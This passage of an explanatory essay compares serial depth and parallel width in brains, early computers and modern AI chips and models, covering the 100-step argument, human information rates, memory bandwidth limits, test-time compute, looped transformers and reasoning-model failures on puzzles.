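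But the proof may have needed much less than the 100 agent-years OpenAI spent. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, so much of the effort probably went into approaches that failed. A single agent might have avoided some of them after learning from the first few failures.

The total may also be too high, because the effort came in stages. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a similar problem for the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, the enlarged effort lasted at most about 38 hours, or 43 agent-years. Later, OpenAI collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on, including to the group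 that then found the proof. These stages had to happen in order, because each used the results of the one before.

The chain of ideas also began years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with Diego Córdoba. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The remaining step was to make the same kind of construction work with a smooth force.

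Running the same model with fewer agents would show how much of the 88 hours was sequential. If none of it was, the W/P + D estimate gives about 37 days for 1,000 agents. If half of it was, the estimate is about 20 days, because the sequential half would take no longer than before. OpenAI's account does not include such a comparison.

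## How the brain manages with slow parts

The human brain is the most familiar example of a slow, wide machine. Its nerve cells, or *neurons*, work millions of times more slowly than the circuits on a computer chip, but billions of them can work at once, and together they recognise a face in a fraction of a second.

### A brain beside a 2026 chip

Neurons signal by *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the *axon*. At junctions called *synapses*, each spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The table compares the brain with Rubin, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2026. The figures for the brain's neurons, synapses and power are the textbook values in *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), except that *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives a range of 10 to 20 watts for power.

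| | Human brain | Basis of the brain figure | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 86 billion neurons | Measured in a few brains | 336 billion transistors |
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | Estimated from small samples | Not comparable |
| Storage | At most about 50 terabytes | Estimated | 0.288 terabytes |
| Pace | A few spikes per neuron per second | Measured in single cells, estimated for the whole brain | About 2 billion cycles per second |
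| Signal speed | About 0.5 to 100 metres per second | Measured | At least 10 million metres per second |
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | Measured | About 2,000 watts |

Rubin's transistor count and memory are Nvidia's specifications, and its other figures are approximate. The neuron count comes from only four brains, which researchers dissolved in 2009 to count cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, and the estimates differ tenfold.

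*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calculates the storage figure by multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by the roughly five bits needed to record the strength of each. This is an upper bound, because many combinations of strengths would not make a working brain. Even so, the brain may well store more than a single chip, although a data centre links thousands of chips.

### The 100-step argument

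In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out how little time slow neurons have for a long calculation. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to combine its inputs and pass on a result, and a person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second. The number of steps that fit in sequence is therefore

0.5 s ÷ 0.005 s = 100

The same limit applies to recalling a name or understanding a short sentence, which also take about a second or less. A chip like Rubin runs a billion cycles in half a second, so a programmer can write a recognition program with millions of steps in a row. The brain cannot run such a program, so if recognition takes more than a hundred steps in total, some of them must happen at the same time. In the W/P + D bound, the brain's D is at most about 100 and its P is in the billions.

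The brain may use even fewer steps in sequence. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each contained an animal. Brain recordings for photographs with and without animals began to differ after about 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 30 steps.

Width has limits too. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives the example of detecting lines in an image. Each eye sends the brain signals from about a million cells, which form about 500 billion pairs. Having a separate neuron for the line between each pair would require hardly any serial depth, but the brain has only about 86 billion neurons. It therefore has to reuse neurons for different jobs or represent a line by a combination of active neurons.

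The argument implies a limit on what a person can do at a glance, but a much looser one on sustained thought. Someone who works on a problem for an hour has time for 720,000 neural steps in sequence.

### Von Neumann's comparison

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, had drawn a similar contrast in *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958, after his death. Neurons were at least 10,000 times slower than the electronic parts of his day, but they were also far smaller and used far less energy. He concluded that large nervous systems would tend to work in parallel and large artificial machines serially.

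He also warned that serial work cannot always be done in parallel, and that a machine doing parallel work in sequence needs extra memory to hold results until it uses them.

Von Neumann's second reason to expect short chains in the brain was that neurons are imprecise. He estimated that the rate of spikes conveys a number to only two or three decimal digits. Small errors accumulate in a long calculation. If each step adds an independent random error of 1 percent, the total error is typically about 10 percent after 100 steps and 100 percent after 10,000.

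His description of artificial machines is out of date. AI chips now do many operations at once and still run at high clock speeds. Rubin's advertised peak is 50 million billion low-precision operations per second, or about 25 million in every clock cycle.

A remaining difference is that a synapse stores a connection's strength where it acts on a signal, so all the brain's synapses are available at once. Rubin can fetch only about 22,000 four-bit numbers from its main memory per cycle, so it reaches its peak speed only if it uses each number in about a thousand operations. This works well when a system answers many people's questions with the same parameters, but a single user's question often leaves much of the chip idle.

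### Why neurons are slow

When a job can be divided into parallel parts, many slow nerve fibres take up less space and use less energy than one fast one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence that communication between neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 35 times as much energy as computation. The paper also reports that the volume and energy use of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, rise with the square of the rate at which it transmits information. Sending ten times as much information along one axon would therefore take about 100 times the volume and energy, while dividing it among ten slow axons would take only ten times as much.

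Power limits the total number of spikes too. About 3 watts of the brain's power goes to computing and signalling, according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. If that figure grew in proportion to the number of spikes, making every neuron fire ten times as often would add 27 watts and more than double the brain's total power use.

The laws of physics would allow much faster neurons. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as the *Landauer limit*. *Does a label survive the loop?* calculates that, at this limit, 20 watts could rewrite 78 billion bits per neuron every second. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical cortical neuron transmits about ten bits per second.

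*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the brain already runs at 79 percent of the best possible efficiency. But its estimate of the minimum power, 2.37 watts, implies that each neuron erases about 9 billion bits a second. That is nearly a billion times what a cortical neuron appears to transmit, so the 79 percent figure probably reflects the model's assumptions. The energy used in learning also suggests that the brain is far from the limit. *Information thermodynamics* estimates that a synapse needs about seven million times the Landauer limit to acquire one bit.

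Distance adds delays that faster neurons would not remove. A signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, the same time as three neural steps. If each neuron finished its step a thousand times faster, in five microseconds, the signal would travel only 50 micrometres during a step, a few times the width of a cell body. Most neurons would be idle because their inputs would still be on the way. A dog's brain running a thousand times faster would therefore need much faster axons as well.

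Faster axons take up more space. In an axon without myelin, a fatty insulating sheath, signal speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the cross-sectional area. An axon with myelin carries signals much faster, but doubling its speed still takes about four times the cross-sectional area.

Thicker axons also push neurons apart, which lengthens the paths between them. In 2002 Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues calculated that delays are shortest when wiring fills about three-fifths of the brain's grey matter, which is close to the share it actually fills. If they are right, making all the wiring thicker would slow the brain down.

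### How much one neuron computes

In the 100-step argument, a single step is whatever a neuron does in five milliseconds. If that step is a long calculation, the brain's serial depth could be much greater than 100.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a single neuron's computation is. They fed realistic patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a *pyramidal cell*, the main type of neuron in the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from the same input. An accurate copy required a network with seven layers. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' institute, that network had about 600 to 900 standard, simple artificial units.

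Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly to one input when nearby inputs are active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to copy it. Human neurons may be even more complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size, regardless of how many layers they had, copied models of human neurons less accurately than models of rat neurons.

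If every neural step were equivalent to seven layers, a hundred steps would be equivalent to 700. That is deeper than most artificial networks, but still far too shallow for a program with millions of sequential steps. The true figure is probably lower, because NMDA receptors stay active for tens of milliseconds. A neuron that makes full use of them may need much longer than five milliseconds per step, so fewer steps would fit into half a second.

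It is also unclear how much of this computing power the brain uses. A network may need many layers to predict how water moves through a stream, even though the water's motion isn't used to solve any problem. ELSC acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which of a neuron's abilities the brain uses. The finding weakens comparisons that count a neuron as one simple unit. It also matters for estimates of the brain's total computing power, such as Turing's and Moravec's, which depend heavily on what each part does. But it doesn't change the main conclusion of the 100-step argument.

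### Ten bits a second

Although many parts of the brain work at once, people seem to think about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister estimate that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second. A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024.

Their main example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English words average about five characters. Each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter from the ones before. The typist's rate is therefore

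2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

A keystroke in English text counts for less than the five or so bits of a choice among dozens of equally likely keys, because English is predictable. Expert typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

To check that fingers were not the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion memorised the cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A record holder in memorising shuffled cards took in about 18 bits per second, and one in memorising binary digits took in about 5.

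Some estimates are higher, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading. Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech, but 13 for its words. "About 10" is best read as somewhere between 5 and 50.

The senses take in more information than the typist puts out. A cone, a cell in the eye that responds to bright light, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels, and its response can change about 20 times a second. Zheng and Meister calculate from this that one cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. That is more than 100 million times the typist's output.

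However, the two figures are not quite comparable, because the typist's leaves out whatever a reader could predict, while the eye's is a maximum that includes the repetition between neighbouring cones. The eye discards much of this repetition. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, at 100 million bits per second or less, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million. The lower estimate reduces the gap to a factor of about a million, which still needs explaining.

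### Serial thought in a parallel organ

It is unclear why the brain, with so many parts working in parallel, doesn't follow many lines of thought at once. Someone at a party can follow one conversation but not ten, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, though considering many at once would be extremely useful. Meister told Scientific American that 1,000 parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would narrow the gap.

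A shortage of neurons is an unlikely explanation. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit that makes simple decisions with only 2,000 neurons. They also note that the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, each of which can fly, court and fight.

Zheng and Meister think evolution may partly explain why we think about one thing at a time. The first brains probably steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time. Abstract thought may have inherited the same limit. This explains why an animal must settle on one action, but not why it can't compare several in parallel first. Zheng and Meister also suggest that the front of the brain may contain thousands of small modules, each for a different brief task, and that switching between them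 takes many neurons. They describe this idea as very speculative.

The 100-step argument applies within a single mental step, where the brain works in parallel. From one step to the next, the brain works largely in series. Recognising a chess position, for example, is one parallel operation that takes perhaps half a second. A player who looks ahead performs many of these operations in sequence, and an hour allows time for about 7,200.

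The main published objection to the figure of 10 bits per second is that it covers only deliberate behaviour. Xie and Alanwar summarise a comment in which the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement accounts for most of a person's information flow and involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument for the 10-bit figure "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

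The choice of task also affects the result, because it determines what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that typing a different letter counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, because the text stays the same. Pressing a piano key slightly harder would count, because the note would be louder.

Zheng and Meister also reply to the objection that people unconsciously absorb far more than they can report. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. But learning that the world contains about 40 degrees' worth of orientations instead of 180 takes only about two bits, so a visible change in the brain need not involve much information. This does not show that all unconscious learning is equally limited. Practising a skill such as cycling may well store a great deal of information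 that nobody can put into words.

The brain can do a lot of computing even when its bit rate is low. A chess player who takes three minutes to choose among 35 legal moves produces about five bits, or 0.03 bits per second, though billions of neurons may have been working throughout. The rate of 10 bits per second limits how fast people can take in and express deliberate choices, but it does not measure how hard a problem they can solve.

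### Small animals with fast vision

Some animals with tiny brains see changes that are too quick for people. A standard measure is the *critical flicker fusion frequency*, the lowest rate of flashing at which a light appears steady. In *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (2013), Healy, McNally and colleagues collected this figure for 34 vertebrate species. The golden-mantled ground squirrel, which has a 3.6-gram brain, had the highest figure at 120 flashes per second, compared with 60 for humans, who have a 1,300-gram brain.

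That comparison exaggerates the squirrel's advantage. The squirrel's figure came from electrical recordings of the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, while the human figure came from what people reported seeing. Later processing may lose some of the flicker that the retina registers. The tree shrew is a fairer comparison because researchers tested its behaviour. It could see flicker at up to 90 flashes per second, faster than a person can, and its 3.4-gram brain is nearly 400 times lighter than a person's.

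These animals are better evidence that quick perception can exist with little capacity than Portia spiders are that patience can make up for a small brain. But small brains do not always come with fast vision. The rat's brain weighs 2.3 grams, and its figure was only 39. The American red squirrel weighs about the same as the ground squirrel and has a slightly larger brain, but its figure was half the ground squirrel's.

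Body weight, metabolic rate and light level together explained 79 percent of the variation between species in the fastest flicker they can see. Light level mattered most. The limit was about 41 flashes per second lower in animals active in dim conditions, because an eye that gathers light for longer sees better in the dark but blurs rapid changes. Small animals and those with a fast metabolism could see faster flicker. Healy and colleagues suggest that large animals gain less from fast vision because they cannot change direction as quickly. Adding brain weight to the analysis did not change these results.

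Flicker rates show how finely an animal's vision divides time, which matters for catching an insect or dodging a hawk. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reports that values range from about 7 to 200 flashes per second across more than 70 species, and that apparently similar animals can differ widely. These rates do not show how quickly an animal thinks, how quickly time seems to pass for it, how many possibilities it can compare, or how far ahead it can plan.

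Even in flight, a fly's fast vision may produce deliberate-looking actions that carry little information per second. Zheng and Meister analysed an experiment in which a tethered fruit fly tried to turn with its surroundings as they rotated. Its turning responses conveyed about 0.6 bits per second, roughly a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system can carry about the same kind of movement. A fly in free flight controls more than one kind of turn, so its total rate must be higher, but nobody has measured it.

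## Fast small computers and AI models

Most computers have had faster parts than a brain but a smaller memory. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered what such a machine would need to pass for a person in a typed conversation. At the time, the computer at Manchester University could store about 20 kilobytes.

### Turing's three requirements

Turing's answer was adequate storage, enough speed and a suitable programme. The three correspond closely to capacity, speed and method.

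Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing favoured the low end. He suspected that most of this storage held visual memories and that higher thinking used only a small fraction. He thought a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, should be enough for the conversation, at least against a blind questioner. That was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine and half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

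Turing thought that computers were probably fast enough already. The parts of a 1950 computer that corresponded to nerve cells were about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he considered a margin of safety. But one such part could therefore do the work of only about a thousand neurons, and the brain has billions working at once.

A modern language model gives some idea of how far off Turing was. A model with a billion four-bit parameters takes up four billion bits, four times his allowance, and does about two billion multiplications and additions to write one token. The earliest electronic computers did a few thousand calculations a second, so they would have needed about a week per token. To run this model at the pace of conversation, the Manchester machine would have needed about 24,000 times its storage and several million times its speed. A better method might need much less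 storage and speed, but nobody has found one.

Turing saw writing the programme as the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to finish it. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it instead, which is closer to how companies now make AI models.

### Moravec's chart

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, plotted machines and animals by their memory and their processing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Each division on either axis represents a factor of a thousand. He placed each animal by the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate its behaviour.

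This means that a high rating in one activity says little about others. IBM's Deep Blue rates 3 million MIPS at chess but only a thousand at anything else. People rate 100 million MIPS as thinkers, yet Moravec puts their general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. (Zacharias Dase did slightly better, at 64 small multiplications in 54 seconds.)

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, derived the figure for the brain from the retina. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and movement, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes

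1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. This last step is the weakest because Moravec scaled by volume. By his own count, the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give a million MIPS. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes.

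On these figures the brain has one megabyte per MIPS, as did typical computers from the 1940s to the 1990s. A machine with this ratio can run through its whole memory in about a second. Moravec used Apple's early Macintosh computers to show what happens when speed and memory are out of proportion. The first, from 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte. It could run through its memory in a quarter of a second and seemed very fast to people, but it had room only for small programs. The last model with the same processor speed had four megabytes. It took eight seconds to run through its memory, and users found it intolerably slow.

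Some jobs suit an unbalanced machine. Aircraft controllers and video processors need many MIPS for each megabyte, because they process each moment's data quickly and then discard it. A data archive needs a lot of memory relative to its speed.

By Moravec's standard of one megabyte per MIPS, today's AI chips have far too little memory for their speed. Nvidia's Rubin peaks at 50 billion MIPS if each low-precision operation counts as an instruction. That is 500 times Moravec's figure for the brain, but the chip has only about 1/350 of the memory he gives for the brain. Low-precision operations do less than ordinary instructions, so the exact factor of 500 means little, but no plausible correction would bring the chip up to Moravec's standard.

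### Waiting for memory

At its peak rate of calculation, Rubin could go through all of its memory in about six microseconds. In practice it takes about 13 milliseconds, because the main memory is on separate chips beside the processor and the connections carry only about 22 terabytes a second.

This delay greatly slows language models. To write a token, a standard model uses every parameter once, in one multiplication and one addition. Suppose it has 100 billion parameters at four bits each, or 50 gigabytes. Rubin can do the arithmetic for one token in about four microseconds, but fetching the parameters takes 2.3 milliseconds, nearly 600 times as long. The chip therefore cannot generate more than about 440 tokens a second for one user, however fast its circuits are.

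The delay from fetching parameters matters less when the chip serves several hundred users at once or processes a long question, because it then uses each parameter many times per fetch. The chip can't reuse parameters this way across the tokens of a chain of thought, because the model must finish each token before starting the next. Each token also takes longer as the chain grows, because the model has to fetch stored data on all the earlier tokens.

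Engineers could avoid the delay by keeping the parameters on the processor itself, but space there is scarce. On-chip memory is faster than main memory but holds less, because it usually needs six transistors for each bit, while main memory needs one transistor and a capacitor.

The alternative is a smaller model. With a billion parameters instead of 100 billion, the limit rises from 440 tokens a second to 44,000. A small model can therefore write about a hundred tokens of reasoning while a large one writes a single token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which narrows the gap.)

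### Small models that think longer

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra test-time computation with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the questions came from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

A fair comparison has to include the cost of training, because a larger model costs more to train as well as to run. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as writing one. If the larger model is M times the size, the small model can use

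M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual computing per answer for the same total cost. R is the number of tokens the model will write in its working life divided by the number it read in training. Snell and colleagues tried three values. With M at 14, the small model gets about 258 times its usual computing when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and only 16 times when R is 22. The more people use a model, the less extra thinking each of them can have for the price of a larger one.

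The small model used the extra computing either to revise its answer repeatedly or to write many solutions while a second model scored the steps and picked the most promising. On easy and medium questions, this often beat the larger model, especially at low R. On the hardest questions, the extra computing helped very little, and the larger model did better.

This result follows partly from how Snell and colleagues defined "hardest." They sorted the questions by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. If the model solves a question one time in 20, 64 attempts have a 96 percent chance of including a correct one. If it solves a question one time in 10,000, even 258 attempts have less than a 3 percent chance. Extra attempts therefore do little for questions the model almost never gets right.

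Later work pushed the exchange much further. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The comparison somewhat favors the small models because it counts only the parameters of the model that writes the solutions, not those of the model that scores them.

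Mathematics problems also suit small models because a wrong answer is often easy to detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that more thinking is most likely to beat a larger model when checking an answer takes little work. An open-ended question, such as how to improve a school, has no such check, so a model that generates a hundred proposals has no reliable way to choose among them.

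A larger model may also use its thinking time better, because its attempts are better and more varied. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) gives some evidence of what size adds. It used a simple program to predict the final answers of DeepSeek's R1 and smaller models derived from it, based on each model's internal activity while it was still reasoning. On multiple-choice exam questions, the program could predict the answer earlier in larger models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model took longest to settle on an answer, though the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models differed little. The larger models probably remembered many of the answers, while the smallest had to work them out.

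### Using the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth, such as GPT-6 Astra, can also think longer without writing anything, because running the same layers again adds serial depth but no parameters.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) first tried this on addition in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. A one-layer transformer almost never added 32 three-digit numbers correctly. When it applied that layer 12 times, it was right 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for a model with 12 different layers.

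They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The scores below are average percentages on four groups of tests.

| Type of task | 4 layers, used once | 4 layers, used six times | 24 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Answering from a supplied text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
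| Simple reasoning steps | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

Repeating the four layers closed about half the gap in recalling facts and three-quarters in word problems. In simple reasoning, such as working out b from "a = 1, b = a", the small model overtook the large one.

Each additional repeat raised accuracy by less. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of layers the text passed through, counting repeats, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Going from 4 layers to 8 therefore helps about as much as going from 24 to 48, which requires six times as much extra computing.

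Repeating layers improves general text prediction much less than adding new ones. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) found that running a block of layers r times helps about as much as giving the block r^0.46 times as many parameters. Running it four times is therefore equivalent to about 1.9 times the parameters, while four separate blocks would have four times the parameters. A model with 410 million parameters that ran its repeated block four times predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

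The method may still suit fast chips with little memory. If the repeated layers fit on the processor, it can reuse them without fetching them from main memory again.

### Facts that thinking cannot supply

If facts take up parameters, that would explain why repetition, which adds none, improves factual recall only slightly. Researchers have measured how many facts a parameter can hold by training models on invented biographies, whose information content they know exactly. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites a capacity of about two bits per parameter after enough training, and a later finding that looping does not raise it. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes the same later work, on a model called Ouro, in which looping left capacity unchanged but greatly improved the model's ability to combine facts.

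At that rate, a billion parameters hold two billion bits, the same as Turing's figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Picking out one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so a birth date takes seven or eight parameters. Storing the birth dates of eight billion people would take about 60 billion parameters, not counting the names.

Suppose someone asks a model for a person's birth date that it has not stored, and neither the question nor anything else it has stored gives a clue. Imagine two worlds in which the person was born on different days but the model's training data is the same. The model has the same parameters and receives the same question in both, so it computes the same answer, which must be wrong in at least one of them. A billion more steps would not help, because those steps would also be the same in both worlds. Random choices don't help either, because they are no more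 likely to pick the right date than any other. The argument is similar to the one for matching two strings with too little memory.

Longer thinking can still help with facts in other ways. A model may work out a fact from others, such as the date of a treaty from the year before it. It may also recall a stored fact that it could not reach at first, which could be why repetition raised factual recall at all in the experiment by Saunshi and colleagues. With a search engine, it can look the fact up, and then a small fast model may do as well as a large one.

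Common sense seems to depend on stored knowledge too. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), repeating layers improved performance on mathematics but did little for common-sense questions, where adding memory banks helped. The experiments used small models, so the results may not hold for models with billions of parameters, which already store far more knowledge.

### A seven-million-parameter puzzle solver

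A small model has its best chance on puzzles such as Sudoku, which need no outside facts. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then uses them to improve the draft. It runs three cycles per round, for up to 16 rounds. After 16 rounds, the puzzle has passed through the equivalent of 672 layers.

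The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. ARC-AGI tests whether a solver can infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudokus | Large mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, general version | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM, Sudoku version | 5 million (19 million for larger grids) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
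| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4, thinking | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

TRM beat R1 on all four tests with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. But R1 can also write a letter or explain a disease, whereas TRM needs separate training for each kind of puzzle. For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 rearranged copies. An ordinary Sudoku program solves such puzzles almost instantly, with no training and very little memory, so the result matters for what it shows about neural networks, not as a way to solve Sudokus.

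Repetition helped with Sudoku. TRM solved 63.2 percent of the puzzles when each round passed them through 7 layers in total, and 87.4 percent when each round used 42. Using four different layers instead of two, at about the same total depth, lowered the score to 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorised the few training puzzles instead of learning a method.

The ARC-AGI score depends much less on repetition. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a public copy of TRM that scored 40 percent and found that it reached 38.25 percent after the first of its four cycles. The 40 percent also depended on a vote across answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, and a single attempt scored 29.25 percent. When the researchers replaced the label that identifies the puzzle, the score fell to zero. They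 suggest that the label may act as a key to a stored procedure for that puzzle, which would make it hard to use the model on a new one.

Running TRM for far longer than in training kept raising its Sudoku score, according to work described in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026). The paper also lists successors to TRM that solve up to 99.9 percent of the hard Sudokus. Its own simpler design gained 5.4 points over TRM on ARC-AGI-1 but only half a point on ARC-AGI-2, and all these systems still solve only puzzles.

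### Thinking longer without doing better

Extra thinking can also stop helping on puzzles that supply all the facts needed to solve them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

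On small puzzles, models did as well without written reasoning as with it, and sometimes better. On medium ones, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost nothing with or without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. In the river puzzle, Claude failed with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help.

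Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning. Alex Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full solution with at most 12 disks. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the models lost marks for failing to solve it. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

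Lawsen is right about the largest puzzles, but the models also failed on puzzles well below that size. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people has a solution. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have left, and some do write that they are cutting a list short. But stopping early cannot explain a wrong move near the start of a list. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a textbook exercise, shows that a model knows the method but doesn't show that it can carry it out.

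Small errors probably explain part of the collapse. If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong and never corrects itself, its chance of finishing is 73 percent with five disks, 8 percent with eight and 0.004 percent with ten. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. But a steady rate doesn't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake within the first 50 with twelve.

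In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length. They asked copies of the model for one move at a time, giving them the current position and the rule to follow, and accepted a move only when it led the copies' vote by a large enough margin. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The method and the record of the position came from outside the model, much as a person doing a long calculation might rely on written instructions and paper.

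The Tower of Hanoi is an odd test of how hard a problem a model can solve. A player who knows the rule for solving it has nothing left to discover, and each extra disk doubles the length of the answer. A model that wrote a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more disks in the same time.

Models have a milder version of the same trouble with ordinary questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional stretch of reasoning helped less than the one before, and that models sometimes abandoned a correct answer. Stopping at a moderate length could save much computing with little loss of accuracy.

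A simple calculation shows why revising for longer need not lead to the right answer. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, a model that kept revising turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose that this happens at every revision, and that each revision also repairs 10 percent of the wrong answers. The share of correct answers then settles at

10 / (10 + 38) = 21 percent

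and stays there however many revisions follow. A model that can recognise its best answer and keep it avoids this ceiling, which is why Snell and colleagues added a step to choose among the revisions.

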